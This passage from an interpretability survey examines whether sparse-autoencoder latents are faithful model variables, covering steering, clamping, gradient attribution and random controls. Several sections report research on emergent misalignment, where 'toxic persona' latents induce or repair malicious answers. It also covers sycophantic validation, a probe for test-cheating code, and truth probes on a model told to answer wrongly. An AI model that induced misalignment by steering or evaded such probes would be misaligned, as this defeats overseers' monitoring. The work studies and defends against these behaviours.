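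The simplest procedure is to add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The alternative is clamping, which fixes the latent at a chosen value c whatever value z the encoder gave it. If the researcher keeps the reconstruction error, as in a careful ablation, clamping gives

h′ = h + (c − z)d

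Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that changes from token to token, and clamping to zero is ablation. In the small SAE from the first section, the first latent is 1.6 on the activation (2.0, 0.3). Clamping it to 5 adds 3.4 and gives (5.4, 0.3), while adding with α = 5 gives (7.0, 0.3). The two procedures give the same result when the latent starts at zero, as it does on most tokens.

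Researchers have no common unit for steering strength. Some measure it in multiples of the latent's highest value on ordinary text, others relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer, and others in raw units that depend on the length of the decoder directions. A strength of 10 may therefore change activations much more in one paper than in another. Many researchers try a range of strengths and report the best result that keeps the model's output coherent, so their scores describe the most favourable setting.

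### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Clamping this latent to ten times its highest observed value made the model identify itself as the bridge.

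A latent for errors in computer code gives better evidence, because the predicted effects were more specific. Clamping it high on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, and clamping it on code that did something else made the model act as if the code performed addition.

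Templeton and colleagues call such steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. They labelled the latents using text that activates them, then intervened on text where the latents were inactive, so the effects could have failed to match the labels.

The steering results call for caution because interesting effects typically required clamping a latent outside its observed range. The researchers usually experimented with values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The researchers suspect that large values are necessary because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents are normally active together. If so, a single latent at its natural value carries only part of what the model uses.

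### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The strongest positive results concern emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared latent activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour.

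They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They then adjusted the steering strength for the most promising latents so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted. The most effective one activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several others concern sarcasm.

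The "toxic persona" latent made the model recommend illegal actions more often without making it less accurate, whereas a satire latent made it give false answers. A general loss of quality would not produce this difference.

Some of the supporting evidence does not depend on steering. The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the models tested. The increase was already visible when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. A "bad boy persona" or similar character also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to give bad advice.

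Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward audit because they already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce it easily and had prompts that triggered it. They also selected the latents by their steering effect on the same 44 prompts they used for their main misalignment score. This probably introduced some selection effect, although the latents worked across several fine-tuned models.

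#### A comparison with random latents

Other latents among the 2.1 million might have worked as well as the ten chosen. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models and added a random control. For each model, they listed the 200 latents whose activity differed most between a harmful fine-tune and a harmless one in the same field, such as medical advice. They picked candidates from these lists by label, favouring themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. They steered at every token and measured the share of answers that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

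| Model | Latents steered | Latents that induced misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best latent | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The control was 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same pools. The best rate for a random latent averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, against 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the chosen latents. Fine-tuning had changed the random latents too, so the difference comes from choosing by label. The labels therefore carry information about how a latent affects the output, but they are far from reliable, since four out of five chosen latents did not induce misalignment.

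This control does not establish whether the latents explain why the fine-tuned models misbehave. Adding a direction associated with villains may produce villainous text in any model, regardless of what fine-tuning did. The 62% for Gemma 3 shows that steering can have a stronger effect than fine-tuning did, but a stronger effect is not evidence of a better explanation.

Subtracting latents from the misaligned models tests the cause of misalignment more directly, but the results are mixed. Subtracting one latent reduced Gemma 2's rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in every field, but the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair it across fields. Adding latents that the harmful fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's rate in the medical field from 27.5% to 1.25%, and one for an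 assistant describing its role reduced Llama's from 22.9% to 1.7%. Because such different changes all restore good behaviour, the success of any one is weak evidence that it reverses the original cause.

#### Blocking the latents during training

A February 2026 experiment avoids extreme activations altogether. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first found latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could both induce and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while penalising any increase in those latents relative to a frozen copy of the original model:

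penalty = max(0, z_tuned − z_original)²

If a latent's activation is 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the tuned one, the penalty is 0.25. If the activation falls to 0.7, the penalty is zero. For latents that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The training loss includes the sum of these penalties, multiplied by a constant.

At one setting of that constant, blocking cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields, although the latents came from the financial one. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by a relative 4.1%. Because that task was to give bad advice, the models still mostly behaved as trained within it, but most of the spread to other subjects disappeared. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured this on prompts they had not used to select the latents, and they report that further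 experiments tie the reduction to the selected latents.

This is better evidence that the model naturally uses these latents than adding a large vector would be, because the penalty keeps the latents near their ordinary values. It suggests that ordinary fine-tuning spreads misalignment through these latents, but they are not the only route. Misalignment could return with prolonged training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model shifting to other latents or layers. The penalty applies only to what the SAE's encoder detects, so training can also favour directions that the encoder misses.

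### Comparison with simpler methods

If latents are the model's own variables, one might expect steering with them to work unusually well. The usual alternative, a difference of means, needs labelled examples but no SAE. A researcher collects activations on text that has some property and on text that lacks it, subtracts the second average from the first, and adds the result to the model's activations as it runs.

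Templeton and colleagues informally compared steering with latents to steering with vectors each built from only a few examples. Across seven concepts, the vectors worked about as well as the latents for two and had no useful effect for the other five. But the researchers had chosen concepts for which steering with latents was already known to work, and they note that the vectors might match or beat latents if built from more examples.

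Larger comparisons have been less favourable to SAEs. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering a model towards specified concepts, concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this, finding that SAEs come close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. Part of the earlier gap was therefore due to how the latents were chosen and labelled. However, needing supervision weakens the case for SAEs, since much of their appeal is that they find directions without it.

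#### The language-steering benchmark

CLaS-Bench, published by Gurgurov and colleagues in 2026, tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, averaged over 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers:

score = 2 × language × relevance / (language + relevance)

A method that always gets the language right but has a relevance of 50 would score 67. A plain difference of means scored 84.5, while a difference of means computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. Asking for the language in an English prompt scored 67.7.

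The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to the dictionary. In the selected settings, the plain method steered at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25. SAEs were available at only five layers, so the SAE method had fewer layers to choose from. The reported strength was 5 for both, but the benchmark's text also gives 15 as the strength at which the SAE method peaked. The experiment added the reconstruction error back, so the gap was not caused by replacing activations with a poor reconstruction. The result favors the plain method as a complete procedure, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

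The procedure also matters a lot among methods that don't use an SAE. A linear probe's direction scored 48.6 and the direction from principal component analysis scored 15.1, so working directly with activations did not guarantee a high score.

The arithmetic makes the size of the gap somewhat surprising. Averaging the earlier decomposition of an activation, h = b + Dz + e, over each set of text and subtracting gives

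D(mean z₁ − mean z₂) = (mean h₁ − mean h₂) − (mean e₁ − mean e₂)

If a researcher keeps every latent, the SAE version is the plain difference minus the part in the reconstruction error. At the same layer and strength, the SAE version can do much worse than the plain difference only if the error contains much of the useful signal or the researcher discards that signal when selecting latents. Selecting latents could also help by removing differences unrelated to the target.

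There is some evidence of such a benefit. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared the two approaches on three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. Their SAE method kept the latents whose average activations differed most. The table gives success rates.

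| Model and task | No steering | Plain difference of means | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5% | 70.8% | 73.8% |

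The SAE version did better in five of the six comparisons, though its largest gain, on sentiment in Llama 2, came with a drop in fluency from 4.37 to 3.98. These results and those from CLaS-Bench show that the ranking depends on the task and the set-up. Neither experiment gives much evidence about single latents. Liu and colleagues combined a hundred or more in some of their tests, and a sum of many latents can be a good steering direction even if none of those latents is a model variable.

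### Latents that respond and latents that produce

In 2025, Arad and colleagues offered a different explanation for the poor benchmark results. Some latents activate when the model reads about a concept, others make the model write about it, and these are often different latents. Choosing latents by what activates them therefore yields many that have little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues found that choosing latents by their effect on the output closed much of the gap with supervised methods.

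Three other results fit this account. Templeton and colleagues compared latents' activations with the effects of ablating them on two prompts and found a correlation of only 0.12. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents fine-tuning had changed most were no better for steering than those it had changed less. Liu and colleagues tested 32 sets of latents, each combining the 50 top-ranked latents with 50 drawn at random from the next hundred, and some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This is the weakest of the three results, because with 32 random draws a few sets would probably do better by luck.

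Choosing latents by their activation can still work, especially when the aim is to suppress something the model is already doing. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, describes an English answer that drifted into Chinese. Ranking latents by their activation on the faulty answer identified one for Chinese text, and suppressing it stopped the drift. This case is easier than most because the latent was strongly active when the unwanted text appeared.

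Some latents that affect the output must be steered far more strongly than others to change the model's behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) defined a latent's steerability as the lowest steering strength that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on a fixed set of 100 safety-related prompts. They first discarded latents that barely changed the output when clamped, using a check modelled on one by Arad and colleagues. All 300 candidates in Llama 3.1 8B passed, but only 75 did for the SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

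They then asked whether the decoder matrix alone could predict the steering strength required. For each latent, they averaged the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. Latents with a higher average tended to need less strength. The strongest rank correlation was −0.55, in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. It was −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and about −0.2 in Llama, and it disappeared at a late layer of the 2B model.

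The pattern helps rank latents but hardly predicts the actual strength, since a regression on these measures explained almost none of the variation. It also covers only refusals, which were detected by a keyword search with a recall of 57.5%.

The proposed explanation matters more for faithfulness than the correlation does. Decoder directions overlap, so pushing the activation along one also pushes it along its neighbours. Adding ten units along a decoder direction d moves the activation three units along any direction whose cosine similarity with d is 0.3. If the neighbours also promote refusal, they all contribute to the change in behaviour. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but if their explanation is right, the latents that are easiest to steer with may be the ones whose effects depend most on other latents. A researcher who attributes the whole change to the labelled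 latent would then be wrong about which variable the model responded to.

### Why successful steering can mislead

The three-coordinate example from the first section, based on the argument by Makelov and colleagues, shows how much evidence can support a misleading latent. The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and the activations are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The first coordinate is disconnected, because no later layer uses it, and the second is dormant, because it is zero on both inputs.

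Suppose an SAE latent has (1, 1, 0)/√2 as both its encoder and decoder direction. Its value is 1.41 on A and 0 on B, so it detects the property that separates them. Adding 1.41 units of the direction to B repeats the earlier edit and raises the output to 1. Subtracting the same amount from A gives (1, −1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

This latent would pass the two-way test that researchers applied to the persona latents, since it induces the behaviour where it was absent and removes it where it was present. Yet the edits never changed the third coordinate. In the second edit, the signal that normally makes the model output 1 was still present, and the edit cancelled it by setting a coordinate that is otherwise always zero to −1.

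Testing the two components separately reveals the problem. Changing only the first coordinate doesn't affect the output, even though that coordinate tracks the property. The entire effect comes from changing the second, which is the same on every natural input. This test is harder to run on a real model because nobody knows in advance how to divide a direction. The example shows that the illusion is possible, but not how often it affects trained SAEs.

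Large steering strengths make this kind of error more likely, because they push activations into regions where later layers may behave in ways they never do on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an edit can leave the normal range because it is too large, combines latents that would not occur together, or changes several places in the network at once. They recommend comparing a latent with random directions of the same length, using naturally occurring values, trying several strengths, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

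Starting from inputs on which the latent is already active should also help. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that plans a car's path from camera images. As they raised or lowered single latents, measures such as sideways displacement and braking changed steadily in one direction. A steady response makes it less likely that the model has broken down at some threshold. But it cannot rule out the illusion, because the output in the three-coordinate example also rises linearly with steering strength.

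Steering effects can also depend heavily on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that amplified a circuit of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B under four wordings of the same classification task. Amplification raised F1 by 37 percentage points with the worst-performing wording and by 3 points with the best. The better prompts left less room for improvement, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a researcher who tried only one wording would have judged the latents' importance very differently depending on which one they chose.

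Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such problems are common. Interventions often change several behaviours at once and affect similar inputs differently. Often several different latents can also be used to produce the same effect, which leaves no principled way to decide which of them is the true cause. In the persona experiments, for example, ten latents in GPT-4o could each induce misalignment. All ten may be part of the mechanism, or steering some of them may only reproduce its effects.

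Successful steering is good evidence that later layers respond to a direction, and if random directions don't have the same effect, it is also good evidence that the response is specific. To show that the model normally uses the latent, researchers must also show that the latent takes on the relevant values without intervention and that the behaviour follows those changes. The blocking experiment comes closest to showing this, but the model eventually learned to get around the block during training.

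A latent can be faithful to the model's computation even if steering with it works poorly. The researcher may have intervened at a layer after the model had already used the variable, or raised one of several latents that represent the same concept and left the others at zero. Some variables also have no effect on their own. Suppose a later layer computes the minimum of two latents, a and b, and b is zero. Raising a from 0 to 10 leaves the minimum at zero, so steering with a has no effect, even though the layer uses a on every token.

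## Why a latent that tracks a behaviour may not drive it

Researchers who want to steer or ablate latents rarely test all of them, because running the model many times for each of several million latents takes too much compute. They usually rank latents by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, using correlations or differences in average activation, and intervene only on the highest-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues chose their candidate persona latents this way. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that the latents whose activations differ most need not cause the behaviour. Intervening can show that some of the selected latents have no effect, but any latents that drive the behaviour and rank too low to be selected are never tested.

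Choosing latents by correlation can still find useful ones. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) recorded latents while a model generated its answers and correlated them with whether the answers were good. It then steered with the best-correlated latent from each layer, at that latent's average strength on successful answers. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%, and refusals of harmful requests from 46.6% to 73.8%. The steering did not help with short factual questions, and average accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with wide variation between runs. Control runs with shuffled success labels and with random latents indicated that the gains came from the correlations.

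A correlation can therefore help identify latents worth testing, but this doesn't show that it can predict what an intervention on them will do.

### The effect of a specified edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define the quantity that the ranking ought to track. Let H be the model's activations at the SAE's layer across the token positions of a prompt, and let F(H) be an output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds a vector Δ(H) to the activations and keeps the reconstruction error. Its intervention attribution is

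α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Marks and colleagues built circuits from the same kind of estimate. The estimate multiplies each coordinate's change by the matching entry of the gradient ∇F(H) and sums the products, and E averages the result over prompts. For example, if the gradient is (0.5, 3) and the edit is (−2, 0), the predicted change in F is −1.

Ablating a latent with value z and decoder direction d adds −zd to the activations, so the attribution is large only if the latent is active and the output is sensitive to its direction. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient needed for every latent. Guo and colleagues use the attribution as a standard for judging correlations.

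To put correlations on the same scale, they fit a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a latent's score across prompts. The score is the dot product of the activation with the latent's decoder direction. The probe's prediction, ρ, is the regression slope β (the probe coefficient) multiplied by the average change that an edit makes to the score. For a given score and output, the correlation is β rescaled.

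### Why activations and outputs are not enough

Suppose a researcher records activations (a, b) on two prompts and gets (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1 and 3. The output could be a, a + 5b or a − 5b. All three formulas fit the data because b is zero on both prompts, and every correlation or probe coefficient is the same under all three. But adding one unit to b changes the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on the formula.

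Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the span of the observed activations' differences, meaning every direction that a weighted sum of those differences can produce. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V and any observed activation x₀, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₀)

On every observed activation, x − x₀ lies in V, so the extra term is zero and F_ζ gives the same output as F. But the gradient of F_ζ is everywhere the gradient of F plus ζ, so the attribution changes by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, scaling a ζ that points along that part can give the attribution any value, so the data don't determine the effect's size or sign.

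This condition held in their experiments. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, because a probe fitted across groups would mostly pick up differences between answers. The evaluation groups had at most 11 prompts, and so at most 10 independent directions, while the models had at least 768 dimensions per token. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed span.

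That figure depends on the prompts used in the experiment, because more prompts would cover more directions. The proof also allows the output to depend on the activations in almost any way that fits the data. Anyone with the model's weights can find out how the output does depend on them by computing the gradient.

### Three sources of disagreement

A linear probe can also mispredict an edit within the observed span. Guo and colleagues split the gap between the two predictions exactly into three terms:

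ρ − α = s + c − e

Each of their examples isolates one term. Where the table gives two values for the activation, they are equally common.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, c | (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance, e | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

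The Stein residual arises when the output is nonlinear. For example, the curve y = x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and has a slope of 3 at both points, but the straight line through them has a slope of 1.

The omitted-variable term matters most for faithfulness. Both coordinates of (X, X) have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Across prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first coordinate rises by 1, so the two are perfectly correlated and the probe predicts an effect of 1. The gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the actual effect is 0. The probe's prediction assumes that the second coordinate changes with the first, as it always does on natural inputs, but the edit leaves the second unchanged.

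A latent that tracks a behaviour is easy to mistake for one that drives it, because language models can hold the same information at several token positions, and feature splitting and absorption can spread one concept over several related latents. A latent that copies a variable without affecting the output would pass any test based on correlation.

The edit–gradient covariance arises because an ablation removes more on some prompts than on others. When the activation is 0, the ablation removes nothing, so the predicted change is 0. When the activation is 2, the ablation removes 2 and the gradient is 1, so the predicted change is −2. The average predicted change is −1. The probe instead multiplies the average edit, −1, by the slope between the two points, 0.5, which gives −0.5.

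In this last example, the probe correctly predicts the effect of the full ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and stays at 0 on the others, an average change of −0.5. The attribution extends a straight line from the starting point and overestimates the change. It only estimates the effect of a finite edit, so it also has to be tested against real interventions.

### Tests on four models

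Guo and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer in each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. They first selected latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each latent helps predict the output while accounting for dependence between latents.

For these latents, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, so the typical probe overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Sampling error alone did not produce a ratio this low in any of 20,000 simulations for each model. In those simulations, each coefficient's true value equalled the attribution, and the median ratio was between 7% and 23%.

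The gradient-based attribution matched the effects of very small steering steps almost perfectly, but this mainly checks the calculation, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. Ablating single latents by setting them to zero is a harder test. The gradient correctly predicted whether an ablation would make the answer more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

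The probe scored worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents that were never active there. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases and typically overstated its size by a factor of about 3 to 18.

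Gradients predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

A latent's rank can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, as one example shows. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the latent it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal made a change to the activations about four times as large. The 23rd latent had therefore been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient correctly predicted both results. However, this example was the only case that met a selection rule requiring attribution to do better than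 FDFI. On a similar prompt about Italy, removing the 23rd latent raised the probability by less than 0.01.

#### Choosing latents by attribution

Guo and colleagues got better evidence by choosing sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and removing them on others. Removing sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than removing sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution sets also did better than FDFI's in 23 of the 28, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma 2 2B.

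Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a similar advantage in two models with unwanted behaviour. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer relative to the good one. For both behaviours, the top 100 latents by this measure included more that could induce or suppress the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

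Attribution differs from the gradient alone. A latent with a large gradient could produce an answer if it were active, whereas one with a large attribution was also active on the given input. This resembles Arad and colleagues' distinction between latents that respond to a concept and latents that produce it, since a latent must do some of both to have a large attribution.

### Very large edits

Attribution becomes unreliable when an edit moves the model's activations far from their original values. When Guo and colleagues added five times a latent's maximum activation, the effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for 65–74% of the latents that FDFI had selected. When they added just the maximum, attribution identified the latent with the strongest steering response in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and task. At five times the maximum, it did so in only 5. Picking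 at random would succeed in about 3. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration clamped its latent to ten times the maximum, so a gradient at the model's normal activation may predict the effect of such steering poorly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network's response to an edit. For a single coordinate changed by δ, a better estimate adds a term for the curvature of the output, F″:

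change ≈ F′(x)δ + ½F″(x)δ²

In the earlier example with output x²/4, setting x from 2 to 0 gives a first term of −2 and a second of +1. Their sum, −1, is the exact change in output. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first, here one half, as a warning sign. If this ratio is near zero, the simple estimate is probably safe, but if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

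The curvature has to be calculated for the whole remaining network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the edited component, with almost no correlation between the two. For large edits, they divided the path into several steps and corrected each one, which cut the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not study how much the nonlinearity of an SAE's encoder would add to the error.

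### Accurate predictions and the model's mechanism

Even perfectly predicting the effect of intervening on a latent would not show whether the latent is part of the mechanism behind a behaviour. Guo and colleagues treat this as a broader question that attribution does not settle.

In the three-coordinate example from earlier sections, the output's gradient is (0, 1, 1), so the misleading latent, with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, has an attribution of 0.71 per unit. This correctly predicts that subtracting 1.41 units of the latent lowers the output by 1. But the model produces its answer through the third coordinate, which the latent's direction doesn't include.

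Like ablation, attribution can miss a latent that the model uses, because the gradient can be zero when another active latent is enough to produce the same answer.

A latent can also have a strong effect without being specific to the behaviour under study. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments, the same latent ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation, and it was the strongest for steering towards either. It activates on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. The latent may cause both behaviours, or it may make the model write in an extreme style that judges mark down on both measures.

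### Latents that a truth probe reads

Auditors often use probes as detectors, for example to judge from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They might then treat the latents a probe relies on as the model's own truth variables. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which was told to give the wrong answer when labelling factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

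They ranked 16,384 latents once by how closely each latent's decoder direction aligned with the probe's direction, and once by the gradient, meaning how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 latents and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's output moved.

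| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the latents high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more than twice as much of the activation, so a smaller edit can't explain why fewer answers flipped.

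Tiwari and colleagues chose the best set of latents by training a filter to reproduce the probe's output from as few latents as possible, taking into account how active each latent was. The filter had no information about the model's answers, yet its latents flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction did (18.1%). This result complicates the paper's title, because this probe's direction did affect behaviour, while ranking latents by geometry alone failed to identify the ones that mattered.

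Intervention attribution multiplies a latent's gradient by the change the edit makes to its activation, so the poor result for gradients alone is not evidence against it. A latent can have a large gradient while its activation is zero. Removing it then does nothing, and attribution would give it a score of zero.

The latents that flipped answers seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct, rather than to represent honesty. In a run with 800 statements, removing the latents high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers only one model, one layer and one SAE.

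The latents may miss most of the relevant signal. A second probe used Qwen3-8B's activations to detect code written to pass visible tests by cheating, and 74% of the probe's signal lay in the SAE's reconstruction error. Removing latents changed about a third of the probe's classifications on reconstructed activations but almost none on the original activations.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

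Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, asked whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also cause them. They used two small Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers trained on latents at the final token of the prompt could tell wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

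Many of the predictive latents seemed to track incidental properties of the questions. The researchers presented each question in several formats and option orders, then measured how much each latent depended on the format, the order, the correct option's letter and the topic. They discarded any latent in the top fifth on any of these measures in any setting. Together with other filters, this cut about 81,000 candidates to 2,205, and they eventually intervened on 55.

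Researchers set each latent to zero or its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. At the question or option tokens, editing the selected latents changed the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. These edits corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. At the final token, editing the selected latents changed the gap less than editing random ones did (0.154 compared with 0.237).

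The effects were very small. In about 41,000 tests on question and option tokens, editing the selected latents changed 35 wrong answers to right ones and 36 right answers to wrong ones. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options could also reverse the direction of an effect. After the researchers adjusted for edit size and other differences, the selected latents' larger effect on the score gap was clear only for edits to the option tokens.

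Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations. Its latents moved the score gap by 1.76 at the final token, far more than the selected or random latents, but corrected wrong answers no more reliably than random ones. They were active on more than half of the prompts, while the typical random latent was active on about one in 750, so the comparison isn't between similar latents. Of the HalluSAE latents, 95.5% failed the test for incidental features in every setting where the method used them. They predicted errors barely better than random sets of latents, with an AUROC of 0.775 compared with 0.761. If random latents predict errors almost as well, a latent's use in a successful classifier is very weak evidence that it is involved in causing them.

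But the filter may have removed some real causes. A model that favours option A will get some questions wrong because of the letter, and a latent that tracks the letter could help cause those errors. The interventions also changed one latent at a time, so they could have missed errors that depend on many latents together.

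## Whether trained dictionaries beat random controls

The ablation and steering experiments compared chosen latents with random latents from the same SAE. A stricter control randomises the whole dictionary, or the language model it describes. Such a control is a null model, which removes what the test should detect and keeps the rest of the set-up.

A trained dictionary's score of 0.90 for the accuracy of its latents' descriptions means little if a random dictionary scores 0.88. The trained dictionary could have scored about the same even if training had found nothing, so the score can't show that its latents are model variables. The trained dictionary may still be faithful, but other evidence is needed to show it.

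### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, but randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. They also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

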